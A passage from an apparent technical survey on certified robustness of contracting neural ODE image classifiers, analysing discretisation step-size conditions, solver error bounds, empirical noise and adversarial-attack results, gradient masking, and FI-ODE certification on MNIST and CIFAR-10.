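Over N = T/h steps, the factor e^(−ρT) in the certificate becomes (1 − 2hρ + h²ℓ²)^(N/2). In the earlier worked example, with ρ = 0.5, T = 1 and a margin of 0.6, the exact flow gave a factor of 0.607 and a radius of 0.233. With ℓ = 2, ten steps of 0.1 give a factor of 0.734 and a radius of 0.193, and a hundred steps of 0.01 give 0.617 and 0.229. At h = 0.25 the factor is 1, so the bound no longer guarantees contraction and the radius falls back to 0.141.

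Large Euler steps can break the contraction guarantee even for dx/dt = −x. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025) point out in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* that each step multiplies distances by |1 − h|, so it is non-expansive only for h ≤ 2. At h = 3, each step moves the state past zero and doubles every distance.

If a flow is only non-expansive, no step size satisfies the bound, and for some of these flows every Euler step does increase distances. One example is rotation at unit speed, where an Euler step moves along the tangent to the circle and ends slightly outside it. Baheri notes that each step of size h stretches distances by a factor of √(1 + h²), so ten steps of 0.1 stretch them by about 5%.

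A more accurate explicit method does not remove the restriction. Runge–Kutta methods evaluate f several times per step to reduce the error, but no explicit Runge–Kutta method preserves non-expansiveness for every flow and every step size, according to *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* (Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues, 2023).

### Implicit Euler contracts for every step size

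The implicit Euler method evaluates f at the end of the step:

x_(i+1) = x_i + h f(x_(i+1), t_(i+1))

Let δ be the difference between two states before the step and δ′ the difference after it. Then δ equals δ′ minus h times the difference in f at the new states. Taking the dot product with δ′ and using contraction gives

δ·δ′ ≥ (1 + hρ)‖δ′‖²

The left side is at most ‖δ‖‖δ′‖, so ‖δ′‖ ≤ ‖δ‖/(1 + hρ). The step contracts for every h > 0, however large ℓ is.

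Cisneros-Velarde and Bullo add that implicit Euler contracts at least as fast as the equation's guaranteed rate, but their inequality is reversed. The guaranteed factor for an implicit Euler step, 1/(1 + hρ), is always larger than the equation's factor, e^(−hρ), so the guaranteed contraction is slower. The difference is small at moderate step sizes. In the worked example, ten implicit steps give a factor of 0.614 and a radius of 0.230.

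The drawback of an implicit step is that the new state appears on both sides of the equation, so every layer has to solve a nonlinear system with as many unknowns as the state has entries. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, tried implicit steps for a gradient flow and found the results uncompetitive and the training time prohibitive. The certificate also has to account for any error left when the iterative solver stops.

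### The step size in the CH-NODE

The digit classifier of Zakwan and colleagues used explicit Euler with h = 0.1. Take the same assumptions as before: κ = 4×10⁻⁴, the largest eigenvalue of KᵀK equal to 1, ‖J‖ = 1 and damping γ = 50. The differential equation then contracts at a guaranteed rate of 0.015. Its Lipschitz constant ℓ can reach c₂√(γ² + 1), which is about 50. The general condition is therefore

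h < 2 × 0.015/50² ≈ 1.2×10⁻⁵

Covering T = 1.2 with such steps would take about 100,000 layers instead of 12.

This limit is far too strict because it combines the slowest contraction with the fastest change of f, as if both occurred in the same direction. In the CH-NODE, the directions that contract slowly are those in which f hardly changes. Cisneros-Velarde and Bullo also warn that using ℓ makes the general bound conservative.

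A direct calculation in two dimensions avoids the problem. As in the damping theorem, choose coordinates in which the Hessian P is diagonal with entries p₁ and p₂. One layer multiplies a small difference by the matrix M = I + h(J − γI)P. It shrinks every difference if all eigenvalues of I − MᵀM are positive. For h < 2γ/((γ² + 1)c₂), which is about 0.04 here, this comes down to

p₁p₂ (2γ − h(γ² + 1)p₁)(2γ − h(γ² + 1)p₂) > (p₂ − p₁)²

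As h tends to zero, the inequality becomes 4γ²p₁p₂ > (p₂ − p₁)², the condition for the differential equation. The worst case again has one curvature at c₁ = 0.0004 and the other at c₂ = 1.0004, which gives h < 0.03.

The same limit holds in higher dimensions. Splitting P into βI + X, as in the calculation of the contraction rate, bounds the Lipschitz constant of one layer by

√((1 − hβγ)² + h²β²‖J‖²) + hαβ√(γ² + ‖J‖²)

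For these weights, each layer's Lipschitz constant is below 1 for step sizes up to h ≈ 0.03. With h = 0.01, 120 layers would have a combined constant of at most 0.984, close to the exact flow's 0.982.

At the published h = 0.1, each layer multiplies a small difference along the steepest direction by as much as 1 − hγc₂ ≈ −4, so one layer can stretch it about fourfold. Without the small contributions of κ and J, the layer computes x − 5 tanh(x) along that direction. Two states that start at 0.001 and −0.001 are more than 5 apart after 12 such layers, whereas the exact flow would bring them together. Even at γ = 25, roughly the smallest damping for which the equation contracts, one layer can stretch a difference about 1.5-fold.

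So the certificate for the differential equation does not automatically apply to the computed network. The calculation does not show that the trained networks expanded, because it uses assumed weights and damping. If γ is near its threshold, hγ‖K‖² is about 2.5‖K‖³, so ‖K‖ below about 0.93 would avoid this overshoot. In the experiment on exploding gradients, the step was 160 times smaller, and none of the recorded sensitivities exceeded 1. Zakwan and colleagues say that in practice h should be small enough for the layers to sample the continuous trajectory, and they leave discretisations that preserve contraction to future work.

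*ResNet After All?* (2020) proposes testing whether a trained network still follows a differential equation by replacing its solver with a more accurate one and checking whether classification accuracy drops. If it does, the weights have adapted to the solver's errors, and training should continue with a smaller solver step. Passing the test makes it more plausible that the network follows a differential equation, but does not bound the network's Lipschitz constant.

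### The convex potential layer

For the gradient-descent field −Wᵀσ(Wx + b) from the previous section, the guaranteed contraction rate can be zero, in which case the general Euler bound allows no positive step size. But unlike with a rotation, a small enough Euler step still preserves the guarantee, because this flow pulls two states together whenever their velocities differ.

Let δ be the difference between two states, and let s be the resulting difference in σ(Wx + b). After one Euler step, the squared distance is

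‖δ‖² − 2h (Wδ)·s + h²‖Wᵀs‖²

Suppose σ never decreases and has slope at most 1, as ReLU and tanh do. Each entry of s then has the same sign as the matching entry of Wδ and is no larger in absolute value, so (Wδ)·s ≥ ‖s‖². Since ‖Wᵀs‖ ≤ ‖W‖‖s‖, the new squared distance is at most

‖δ‖² − h(2 − h‖W‖²)‖s‖²

This never exceeds ‖δ‖² as long as h ≤ 2/‖W‖². Meunier and colleagues take the largest permitted step, which gives the convex potential layer:

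x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b)

The layer is exactly 1-Lipschitz as computed, with no discretisation error to correct for.

With a step this large, the layer no longer approximates the flow it was derived from. For example, let W be a single row w of norm 1, with b = 0 and σ = ReLU. Where w·x is negative, the layer leaves x unchanged. Where w·x is positive, it reflects x across the plane w·x = 0, whereas the exact flow would move x towards the plane without crossing it. The layer therefore folds space along the plane. Folding never increases the distance between two points, so the guarantee still holds.

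The proof depends on the value of ‖W‖. Meunier and colleagues estimate it by the power method, with one iteration per training step and 100 iterations before computing certificates. If the estimate were 1% too low, the step would be too long and a layer could stretch distances by 4%. In the worst case, 30 such layers would stretch distances by a factor of 3.3.

Meunier and colleagues also tried fixed values of h that did not depend on ‖W‖. On CIFAR-10, h = 1 gave a clean accuracy of 85.1%, and h = 0.01 gave 78.5%. They computed no certified accuracy for these networks because the Lipschitz constants were unknown. Each layer's constant is at most the larger of 1 and h‖W‖² − 1, but the product of these bounds over many layers may be too large to be useful.

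Sherry and colleagues increase the number of steps instead of limiting the weights. When h‖W‖² exceeds 2, they divide the step into the fewest equal substeps that bring the value back to 2 or below. For h = 1 and ‖W‖² = 5, that means three substeps with the same weights. If the weights grow during training, the network gets deeper, but its number of parameters stays the same. They argue that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, stops the depth from growing without limit.

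The construction does not cover rotations. For a linear rotation dx/dt = Ax with Aᵀ = −A, Meunier and colleagues suggest the midpoint rule, which evaluates the field halfway between the old state and the new one. This rule preserves every distance exactly but requires solving a linear system.

### Alternating expanding and contracting steps

For their alternating networks, Celledoni and colleagues also derive a condition on the Euler steps themselves, which is stricter than the one for exact flows. The two steps are

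x + h₂ σ(Qx + q)  (may expand)

x − h₁ Pᵀσ(Px + p)  (contracts)

where P and Q are orthogonal matrices and the slopes of σ lie between a and 1. The expanding step has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + h₂. The contracting field has ρ = a and ℓ = 1, so the general Euler bound applies, and the pair is non-expansive if

(1 + h₂) √(1 − 2h₁a + h₁²) ≤ 1

For a = 0.5, the best choice is h₁ = 0.5, which allows h₂ up to about 0.15, whereas the exact flows would allow 0.25. Splitting both intervals in two and alternating the halves allows longer total steps, h₁ = 1 and h₂ ≈ 0.31. Celledoni and colleagues use this version for images. The step sizes are trainable, and after each training iteration the algorithm moves them back into the permitted region if they have left it.

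The published restriction is stricter than necessary. The Jacobian of the contracting step is symmetric, with eigenvalues between 1 − h₁ and 1 − ah₁. For a = 0.5 and h₁ = 0.5, the step's Lipschitz constant is at most 0.75, not 0.87, which allows h₂ up to 0.33. For the same a and h₁ = 1, the published formula allows no expansion, although the contracting step at least halves every distance and would permit h₂ = 1.

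The condition also assumes that P is exactly orthogonal. For convolutional layers, Celledoni and colleagues only encourage orthogonality through a penalty in the loss. If the smallest singular value of P is below 1, the contracting step may shrink distances less than the formula assumes. A strict certificate should use the singular values of the trained weights.

### Adaptive solvers and the error correction

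Many neural ODEs use adaptive solvers, which choose each step size as they go. As *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) explains, such a solver computes each step by two methods of different order and compares the difference between the two results with a tolerance. Because the steps vary from input to input, a bound that assumes two states pass through the same layer does not apply. The computed scores may also jump as the image changes smoothly.

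The contraction bound for the exact flow remains valid, so one can use it and allow for the solver's error. Let E be a proven upper bound on the distance between the computed and exact final states, valid for the image and for every image within the radius to be certified. An error of E changes the lead of one class over another by at most √2 L_ψ E, where L_ψ is the Lipschitz constant of the output layer. It can reduce the true lead at the original image and again reduce the computed lead at the altered one. The certified radius is therefore

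(margin − 2√2 L_ψ E) / (√2 L)

To find E, one can join the solver's points into a continuous curve x̂(t) and compute its residual dx̂/dt − f(x̂, t), which measures how far the curve is from satisfying the equation. *Stability of step size control based on a posteriori error estimates* (2023) describes this method. If the residual's length never exceeds R, contraction limits the accumulated error just as it limited the effect of a constant input:

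E ≤ (R/ρ)(1 − e^(−ρT))

In the worked example, L_ψ is 1.5. A residual of at most 0.02 gives E ≈ 0.016 and reduces the radius from 0.233 to 0.207. The radius is zero once E reaches 0.141.

For flows with a known growth rate but no contraction, the same argument works if the logarithmic norm replaces −ρ. *Dynamical model reduction method for solving parameter-dependent dynamical systems* (2016) uses a local version of that norm, but computes the bound by solving another differential equation numerically, so the bound is approximate. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026), which studies neural networks trained to solve differential equations, also derives a lower bound on the error.

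A residual measured on one image's trajectory does not bound the residuals for neighbouring images, so R has to cover all of them. With explicit Euler, linear interpolation between the solver's points, and weights that are constant in time, the residual is at most hℓ times the greatest speed ‖f‖ at any state the solver visits. A bound on the speed over all possible states and a cap on the step size therefore give an R that holds for every image.

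The solver's tolerance cannot replace E. The solver applies it to the difference between two approximations of a single step, which may both be wrong in the same way. The tolerance also doesn't account for the effect of earlier errors on later steps. Setting it to 0.001 therefore does not prove that the final state is within 0.001 of the exact one.

Contraction does reduce old errors, but formulas for how quickly they fade need checking. Baheri proposes an upper bound on the explicit Euler error proportional to h t e^(−ρt), which peaks at t = 1/ρ and then falls. This shape is right for dx/dt = −ρx, but the bound fails for some spirals. For dx/dt = (−I + 3J)x in the plane, where J is a quarter-turn, with step size h = 0.1 and a start at distance 1 from the origin, the error at t = 10 is about 0.005, while Baheri's formula gives at most 0.0003. The error exceeds the bound because the Euler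 steps spiral inwards more slowly than the exact solution.

Floating-point rounding adds an error that is usually tiny compared with the margin, but a strict certificate must also include it in E or bound it separately for fixed steps. *A posteriori error analysis of round-off errors in the numerical solution* (2015) finds that this rounding error grows in proportion to 1/√h as the step size h shrinks.

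## What tests with noise and attacks show

The accuracies below are all empirical, not certified. The papers that introduced the three contraction-based models covered here report only empirical accuracies.

### The contractive Hamiltonian model under noise

In their 2022 paper, Zakwan and colleagues first trained a plain neural ODE and a CH-NODE to separate six points in the plane, three from each class. The largest radius at which a disc around every point kept the right label was 0.21 for the plain model and 0.7 for the CH-NODE.

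Such a radius is easy to check for inputs in the plane. An exact flow carries the inside of a circle to the inside of the curve the circle becomes, so it is enough to follow points on the circle and see whether any cross a straight decision boundary. This shortcut isn't available for images with 784 pixels.

The main experiment used MNIST digits, with noise added only to the test images. It compared the CH-NODE with a ResNet and with the undamped Hamiltonian network of Galimberti and colleagues. Each result for noisy images in the table is an average over ten noisy copies of the test set. The Gaussian noise levels are variances, and salt-and-pepper noise turns the stated share of pixels black or white.

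| Layers | Network | Clean | Gaussian 0.05 | Gaussian 0.2 | Salt and pepper 5% | Salt and pepper 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ResNet | 97.01 | 63.00 | 52.56 | 59.80 | 42.02 |
| 4 | Undamped | 94.60 | 31.12 | 26.65 | 30.52 | 23.83 |
| 4 | CH-NODE | 92.38 | 81.30 | 77.69 | 79.86 | 63.84 |
| 8 | ResNet | 97.28 | 32.99 | 30.56 | 30.27 | 28.11 |
| 8 | Undamped | 95.17 | 60.80 | 49.88 | 61.15 | 45.62 |
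| 8 | CH-NODE | 89.01 | 86.33 | 81.85 | 84.22 | 72.18 |
| 12 | ResNet | 96.86 | 39.13 | 34.04 | 41.04 | 29.80 |
| 12 | Undamped | 95.23 | 26.79 | 23.53 | 27.48 | 22.75 |
| 12 | CH-NODE | 89.76 | 85.68 | 80.97 | 84.88 | 72.82 |

The CH-NODE was more accurate than the ResNet at every noise level and depth tested, by at least 18 points. With 8 layers and a noise variance of 0.2, it scored 81.85% against the ResNet's 30.56%. But on clean images it scored only 89.01%, against the ResNet's 97.28%. A score of 89.01% is low for MNIST, where a plain linear classifier gets about 92%.

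The undamped Hamiltonian network is a fairer baseline than the ResNet for judging the damped one. Both Hamiltonian networks multiply each layer's correction by the step size of 0.1, while the ResNet adds the full correction to the state. The two Hamiltonian networks differ only in the damping and the very small κ term. With 8 layers and noise of variance 0.2, those changes raised accuracy from 49.88% to 81.85%, but they lowered accuracy on clean data by about 6 percentage points.

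The exact gaps are less reliable than the two decimal places suggest. Under the weaker Gaussian noise, the undamped network scores 31% with 4 layers, 61% with 8 and 27% with 12, which looks more like random variation between training runs than an effect of depth. Averaging over ten noisy test sets doesn't remove that variation, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. When Zakwan and colleagues retrained a plain neural ODE ten times for their 2025 paper, its accuracy under one level of Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Still, the CH-NODE's lead is large at all three depths.

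The noise is also far larger than any perturbation a certificate normally covers. With a variance of 0.2 per pixel, its typical ℓ2 length is √(784 × 0.2) ≈ 12.5 before any clipping, almost 90 times the benchmark radius of 36/255. But the noise is random, so the results are weak evidence about the worst case. The 2022 paper leaves adversarial attacks to future work.

### The regularised convolutional model under attack

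The 2025 paper does include tests with attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and moves the image back into the permitted region whenever a step takes it outside.

Zakwan and colleagues trained a convolutional neural ODE with and without the penalty that encourages contraction, using ten random seeds each. They tested on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives means and standard deviations over the seeds. Its Gaussian noise levels are standard deviations, so 0.2 means a variance of 0.04, and its attack sizes are in ℓ∞.

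| Test | MNIST, plain | MNIST, penalty | Fashion-MNIST, plain | Fashion-MNIST, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98 ± 0.3 | 98 ± 0.1 | 88 ± 0.1 | 88 ± 0.2 |
| Gaussian, 0.2 | 45 ± 21 | 79 ± 8 | 47 ± 4 | 72 ± 2 |
| Salt and pepper, 30% | 42 ± 8 | 48 ± 8 | 38 ± 5 | 42 ± 5 |
| FGSM, 0.03 | 42 ± 9 | 68 ± 4 | 13 ± 1 | 28 ± 2 |
| PGD, 0.03 | 36 ± 11 | 66 ± 4 | 11 ± 1 | 26 ± 2 |

On MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy under PGD attack from 36% to 66% without lowering clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST the gain was smaller, and the network still misclassified about three quarters of the images under attack. Under heavy salt-and-pepper noise, the gain was only 4 to 6 points.

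The table also shows that an attack can lower accuracy more than much larger random noise. On Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian noise with a typical ℓ2 length of 5.6 reduced the plain network's accuracy to 47%, while PGD perturbations with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.84 reduced it to 11%.

### Whether contraction explains the gain

The requested contraction does not easily explain gains this large. At the paper's main target rate, the flow has to shrink distances by only about 10%, because it stops at T = 0.1.

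If the plain flow left distances unchanged, the regularised flow shrank them all by 10%, and nothing else differed, an attack of size 0.03 on the regularised network would do as much damage as one of size 0.027 on the plain network. The plain network's accuracy under PGD was 63% at size 0.02 and 36% at size 0.03, so the regularised network's accuracy at size 0.03 should be about 44%, but it was 66%. The other 22 points must come from something else. The plain flow may have expanded distances while the penalty prevented this in the regularised flow, or the outer layers may have learned different weights.

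The near-identical accuracies for targets from ρ = 0.1 to ρ = 15 are also hard to explain by contraction. If the networks had met their targets, then with the corrected rates the flow would multiply distances by at most 0.995 at the lowest target and 0.47 at the highest. The centre weight of the filter from each channel to itself would have to be −0.5 or lower at the lowest target and −75 or lower at the highest. If contraction were the cause of the robustness, two such networks should differ visibly in how robust they are. Changing the strength of the penalty from 0.1 to 50 also had little effect on average accuracy.

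Training may not have reached the targets, or the outer layers may have cancelled the effect, since their norms are unconstrained. The penalty might also help simply by discouraging large weights. The paper doesn't compare it with an ordinary weight penalty on the same filters, which would have tested this. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the penalty helps in training than that contraction is the reason.

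### The minimal-perturbation model

De Marinis and colleagues tested their smallest-change correction on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. They compared it with the non-expansive gradient field −Aᵀσ(Ax + b), the identity shift of Guglielmi and colleagues, and a version of their own method that changes only the diagonal of the weight matrix. In a further baseline, they left the flow unchanged and chose an output matrix that keeps the classes' directions far apart.

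Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under the largest FGSM attack in the paper. The column heading gives the ℓ∞ size of that attack.

| Network | MNIST, 0.12 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.06 | CIFAR-10, 0.006 | SVHN, 0.012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural ODE | 97.7 / 6.2 | 88.2 / 10.9 | 74.6 / 32.1 | 91.7 / 28.2 |
| Separated output matrix | 97.9 / 7.1 | 88.5 / 14.0 | 74.1 / 30.4 | 91.7 / 26.3 |
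| Gradient field | 90.2 / 43.7 | 83.3 / 41.4 | 75.2 / 41.0 | 90.7 / 47.9 |
| Identity shift | 91.0 / 44.0 | 84.0 / 46.0 | 75.1 / 43.3 | 91.6 / 48.2 |
| Smallest change | 97.7 / 46.9 | 88.4 / 44.0 | 76.2 / 47.3 | 92.2 / 53.3 |
| Smallest diagonal change | 97.8 / 46.7 | 88.4 / 53.0 | 75.9 / 47.9 | 91.9 / 53.4 |

Every method that limits the flow's growth did much better under attack than the plain network, while changing only the output matrix barely helped. This is stronger evidence than the 2025 convolutional experiment that the flow affects robustness. It does not show that the flow has to contract, because De Marinis and colleagues aim for a moderate positive growth rate.

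They conclude that both of their versions outperform the baselines, but on Fashion-MNIST the identity shift beats the unrestricted smallest change at every FGSM size from 0.02 upwards, and only the diagonal version stays ahead. On MNIST, much of the advantage comes from clean accuracy. Attacked accuracy divided by clean accuracy is about 48% for the smallest change, the identity shift and the gradient field, so at this attack size all three lose about the same share of the images they could classify. On CIFAR-10 the ratio is 62% for the smallest change and 58% for the identity shift, so the smallest change is more robust there even after accounting for clean accuracy.

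Even these ratios may overstate how well the new method performs. De Marinis and colleagues chose the target growth rate by cross-validation separately for each attack size, including zero, whereas the gradient field has no such setting to tune. The 97.7% and the 46.9% for MNIST may therefore belong to two different networks, and someone deploying a classifier could not switch between them according to the attack.

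The attacks were also mild. Each took a single step, and the largest on CIFAR-10 was about 1.5/255, roughly a fifth of the 8/255 that Luo and colleagues use as their smaller attack size.

Results from different papers are even harder to compare. Under an FGSM attack of size 0.02 on MNIST, the plain neural ODE of De Marinis and colleagues scored 92%. At the same size, the regularised model of Zakwan and colleagues scored 86%, and its plain counterpart 67%. If both papers scale their pixels to [0, 1], the two plain networks differ by 25 points, more than the 19 points gained from the penalty. One compresses the image to 64 numbers before the flow begins, while the other keeps eight full-size channels, and such choices can affect accuracy as much as the method under test.

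### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD find harmful changes by following the gradient of the loss. If a network's gradients are misleading, these attacks can fail even though a harmful change may still exist nearby, a problem called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

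Contraction makes gradients smaller. FGSM and the ℓ∞ version of PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so shrinking all entries equally doesn't affect these attacks unless the entries round to zero. The attacks can fail, though, if the gradient has the wrong signs.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, found strong signs of gradient masking in their own design. They replaced the first layer of a small ResNet with a differential equation built from skew-symmetric weights. Without adversarial training, the network kept 62.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at ℓ∞ size 0.031, compared with 45.24% for an adversarially trained ResNet.

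Huang, Yu and colleagues then varied the solver in a larger network. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was between 58% and 71% with solvers that adapt their step sizes, but 0% with fixed-step Euler or a fixed-step Runge–Kutta method. They argue that the changing steps disturb the gradients that PGD depends on. Two other attacks supported this explanation. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, reduced the small network's accuracy from 62.35% to 0%, and SPSA, which needs no gradients, reduced it to 11.68%. The adversarially trained ResNet kept 39.77% accuracy under Carlini–Wagner and 65.97% under SPSA.

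Purohit (2023) likewise remarks in *Ortho-ODE* that neural ODEs do poorly against gradient-free attacks. Zakwan and colleagues' networks use explicit Euler with a fixed step, so adaptive step sizes cannot explain their results, though other kinds of gradient masking might.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do more damage than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients do more damage than attacks with access.
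- Attacks of unlimited size fail to reduce accuracy to zero.
- Random sampling finds harmful changes that gradient attacks miss.
- Larger attacks are no more successful than smaller ones.

Recent SVHN results from Luo and colleagues show some of these signs. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 63.0% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 but 69.9% under ten-step PGD, and doubling the size of the PGD attack lowered accuracy only to 69.6%. A ResNet has no differential equation solver that could explain this, so the PGD attack was probably too weak. The 72.8% that their own stabilised neural ODE scored under the same attack is therefore hard to interpret.

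### The transfer test and stronger attacks

Zakwan and colleagues answered the masking objection with a transfer test. They generated adversarial digits by attacking a plain neural ODE and gave them to the regularised network, which has the same architecture. These transferred images fooled the regularised network less often than direct attacks did, whereas they should have fooled it more often if its own gradients were useless. At size 0.03, its accuracy was 64.9% under direct PGD attack and 89.3% on the transferred PGD images. The corresponding FGSM figures were 68.0% and 88.3%.

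The test rules out masking so severe that the regularised network's own gradients are less useful for attacking it than another network's. Two other signs of masking are absent, since PGD did slightly more damage than FGSM and larger attacks did more damage than smaller ones. But the attack borrowed from the other network left 89% accuracy, so an attack using the regularised network's own gradients could easily do more damage even if those gradients were partly masked. Adversarial images often transfer poorly because two networks rely on different features.

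Even a defence with none of the five signs may depend on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights. For a ResNet-50 under PGD at 4/255, the noise appeared to raise accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. The example suggests that the checklist cannot rule out masking in contracting neural ODEs, but not that they depend on it, since they have no random noise.

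The usual stronger test is AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that use different losses, one searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which tests a network of oscillators, relies mainly on a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks and treats PGD, transfer attacks and Gaussian noise as supplementary checks.

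Square Attack would be especially informative for the regularised convolutional model because it could find harmful changes even if the gradients were poor. If it did no more damage than PGD, masking would be a much less likely explanation. Running PGD for more steps could also change the results. When Huang, Yu and colleagues built every block of their network from stabilised differential equations, accuracy was 61.62% after 20 steps but only 24.25% after 1,000. The minimal-perturbation model still needs its first test with an iterative attack, and the CH-NODE paper reports no attack results.

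## Certified accuracies of continuous-depth classifiers

Nobody appears to have published a certified accuracy for a CH-NODE or for a network trained with the contractivity penalty. Zakwan and colleagues (2022) prove that the CH-NODE's flow shrinks small perturbations and call the network robust for that reason. But the proof does not cover the input and output layers, which can amplify a perturbation by any factor. The closest published figures come from other neural ODEs and from equilibrium networks, which use different certificates.

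### What a certified accuracy for a CH-NODE would require

The code for the CH-NODE is public, so one could retrain the digit classifier and certify it. This would take four things:

1. The Lipschitz constants of the input and output layers.
2. A contraction rate calculated from the final weights and the final damping γ.
3. A bound for the Euler layers that the computer evaluates.
4. The margin of every image in the test set.

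The certified accuracy at the benchmark radius of 36/255 is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a margin above √2 × 0.141 × L, or about 0.2L.

The bound for the Euler layers could be small enough to give useful radii or far too large, depending on the unreported values of ‖K‖ and γ. With the published settings of 12 layers, h = 0.1 and κ = 4×10⁻⁴, and with ‖J‖ = 1, the layers together stretch distances by at most 0.1% if ‖K‖ is 0.5 in every layer and γ is 13, just above the threshold for contraction. If ‖K‖ is instead 1 and γ is 50, the bound for each layer is about 4 and the product over all 12 is about 17 million, so no image would get a useful radius.

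Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, which for the published CH-NODEs was at most 92.38%.

The regularised convolutional model could reach a higher certified accuracy, since its clean accuracy on MNIST is 98%. It runs only to T = 0.1, so if its weights allowed distances to grow at an exponential rate of 5, the exact flow would stretch them by a factor of at most 1.65. But Zakwan and colleagues only encourage contraction during training, so one would have to compute a rate from the final weights before certifying a radius.

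### How FI-ODE certifies an image

Huang and colleagues report certified accuracies for FI-ODE on the full test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. FI-ODE takes the image u as a constant input to dx/dt = f(x, u). For ten classes, the state x is a point in the probability simplex, the set of all lists of ten non-negative numbers that add up to 1. For every image, x starts at the centre, where all ten numbers are 0.1, and the position of the largest number at the end gives the predicted label.

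For an image of class a, the lead of a is x_a minus the largest of the other nine numbers. The decision boundary of class a consists of the states where this lead is zero, including the centre. If the lead is increasing at every state on the boundary, the trajectory enters the region of class a immediately and can never leave, because leaving would require the lead to decrease at the boundary. Control theorists call such a region forward invariant.

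A certificate has to cover perturbed images as well. At a boundary state where a is tied with class b, the lead over b grows at the rate f_a(x, u) − f_b(x, u). If the image changes by at most ε, f changes by at most Lᵤε, where Lᵤ is the Lipschitz constant of f in the image. The growth rate of the lead then falls by at most √2 Lᵤε. So the label cannot change if

f_a(x, u) − f_b(x, u) > √2 Lᵤε

at every boundary state x and for every class b tied with a there. This is the margin condition from "How a contraction rate becomes a certified radius", applied to rates of change instead of final scores. With Lᵤ = 1 and ε = 0.141, the lead has to grow at a rate above 0.2 everywhere on the boundary.

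Huang and colleagues state the condition for the function V = 1 − lead, which has to decrease, and describe a decreasing V as a contraction condition. It is not contraction in the sense used here, because it says nothing about the distance between two trajectories. For example, suppose there are two classes and the lead m follows

dm/dt = 0.3 + m − 1.3m²

At the boundary, where m = 0, the lead grows at rate 0.3, so states on the right side stay there. With Lᵤ = 1, this growth rate certifies a radius of 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.212. But the flow stretches some distances: two states with leads of 0 and 0.1 move apart because their leads grow at rates of 0.3 and 0.387.

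Unlike a contraction rate, which holds for all images at once, the boundary condition needs a separate check for each image.

The boundary condition does not depend on T and can be checked without solving the equation. It applies to the exact flow and carries over to explicit Euler for small enough steps. If class a's lead over class b is m at some state, there is a boundary state within distance m where a and b are tied. The lead over b is increasing there, so at the original state it can shrink at a rate of at most √2 ℓm, where ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of f in the state. An Euler step therefore cannot eliminate the lead if the step size h is at most 1/(√2 ℓ), provided the step also stays in the simplex.

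### Covering the whole boundary

Huang and colleagues keep Lᵤ small by using orthogonal layers, whose weight matrices preserve lengths. The image passes through four convolutional and three linear orthogonal layers before it is combined with the state. ReLU never increases distances either, so Lᵤ is at most 1.

Keeping the state in the simplex makes it possible to check the entire boundary. If the state could be any list of ten scores, the boundary would extend to infinity, and no finite set of small neighbourhoods could cover it. To keep the state in the simplex, FI-ODE replaces the network's output with the nearest vector whose entries sum to zero and whose i-th entry is no lower than about −2x_i. The first condition keeps the sum of the state's entries at 1, and the second slows the decrease of any entry near zero so that it never becomes negative. This projection does not increase Lᵤ.

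The certificate uses a grid of boundary states whose coordinates are multiples of 1/N. Huang and colleagues prove that every boundary state is within 1/N of a grid point in each coordinate. They then check the condition at each grid point and throughout a small neighbourhood around it.

They compared two ways of checking the neighbourhoods. The simpler one uses the Lipschitz constant of f in the state, and the other uses CROWN, a verifier that encloses a network's outputs between linear functions of its inputs. The table gives the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141.

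| Check | N | Grid points | Time (s) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | 20 | 367,000 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Lipschitz | 30 | 5.5 million | 1.37 | 27.40 |
| Lipschitz | 40 | 41.3 million | 2.8 | 33.46 |
| CROWN | 40 | 41.3 million | 240 | 42.27 |

A coarse grid fails because each grid point has to cover a large neighbourhood. With N = 20, a boundary state can be up to √10/20 ≈ 0.16 from its grid point. If f has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the state, the growth rate of the lead can differ by 0.22 over that distance, so the rate required at the grid points rises from 0.2 to 0.42. With N = 40, the required rate rises only to 0.31.

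The Lipschitz check has a flaw. Huang and colleagues take the Lipschitz constant with respect to the state to be 1 because the layers are orthogonal, but the projection also depends on the state. Where the projection is active, it can set the rate of change of x_i to about −2x_i, which has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The CROWN check bounds the projection separately, so the 42.27% does not depend on this assumption.

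The times are evidently per image, since 41 million states take a few seconds even for a small network. At 240 seconds each, the correctly classified images in the CIFAR-10 test set would take about three weeks on one graphics card. The grid also grows very quickly with the number of classes, and would have more than 10³⁰ points with 100 classes and N = 40.

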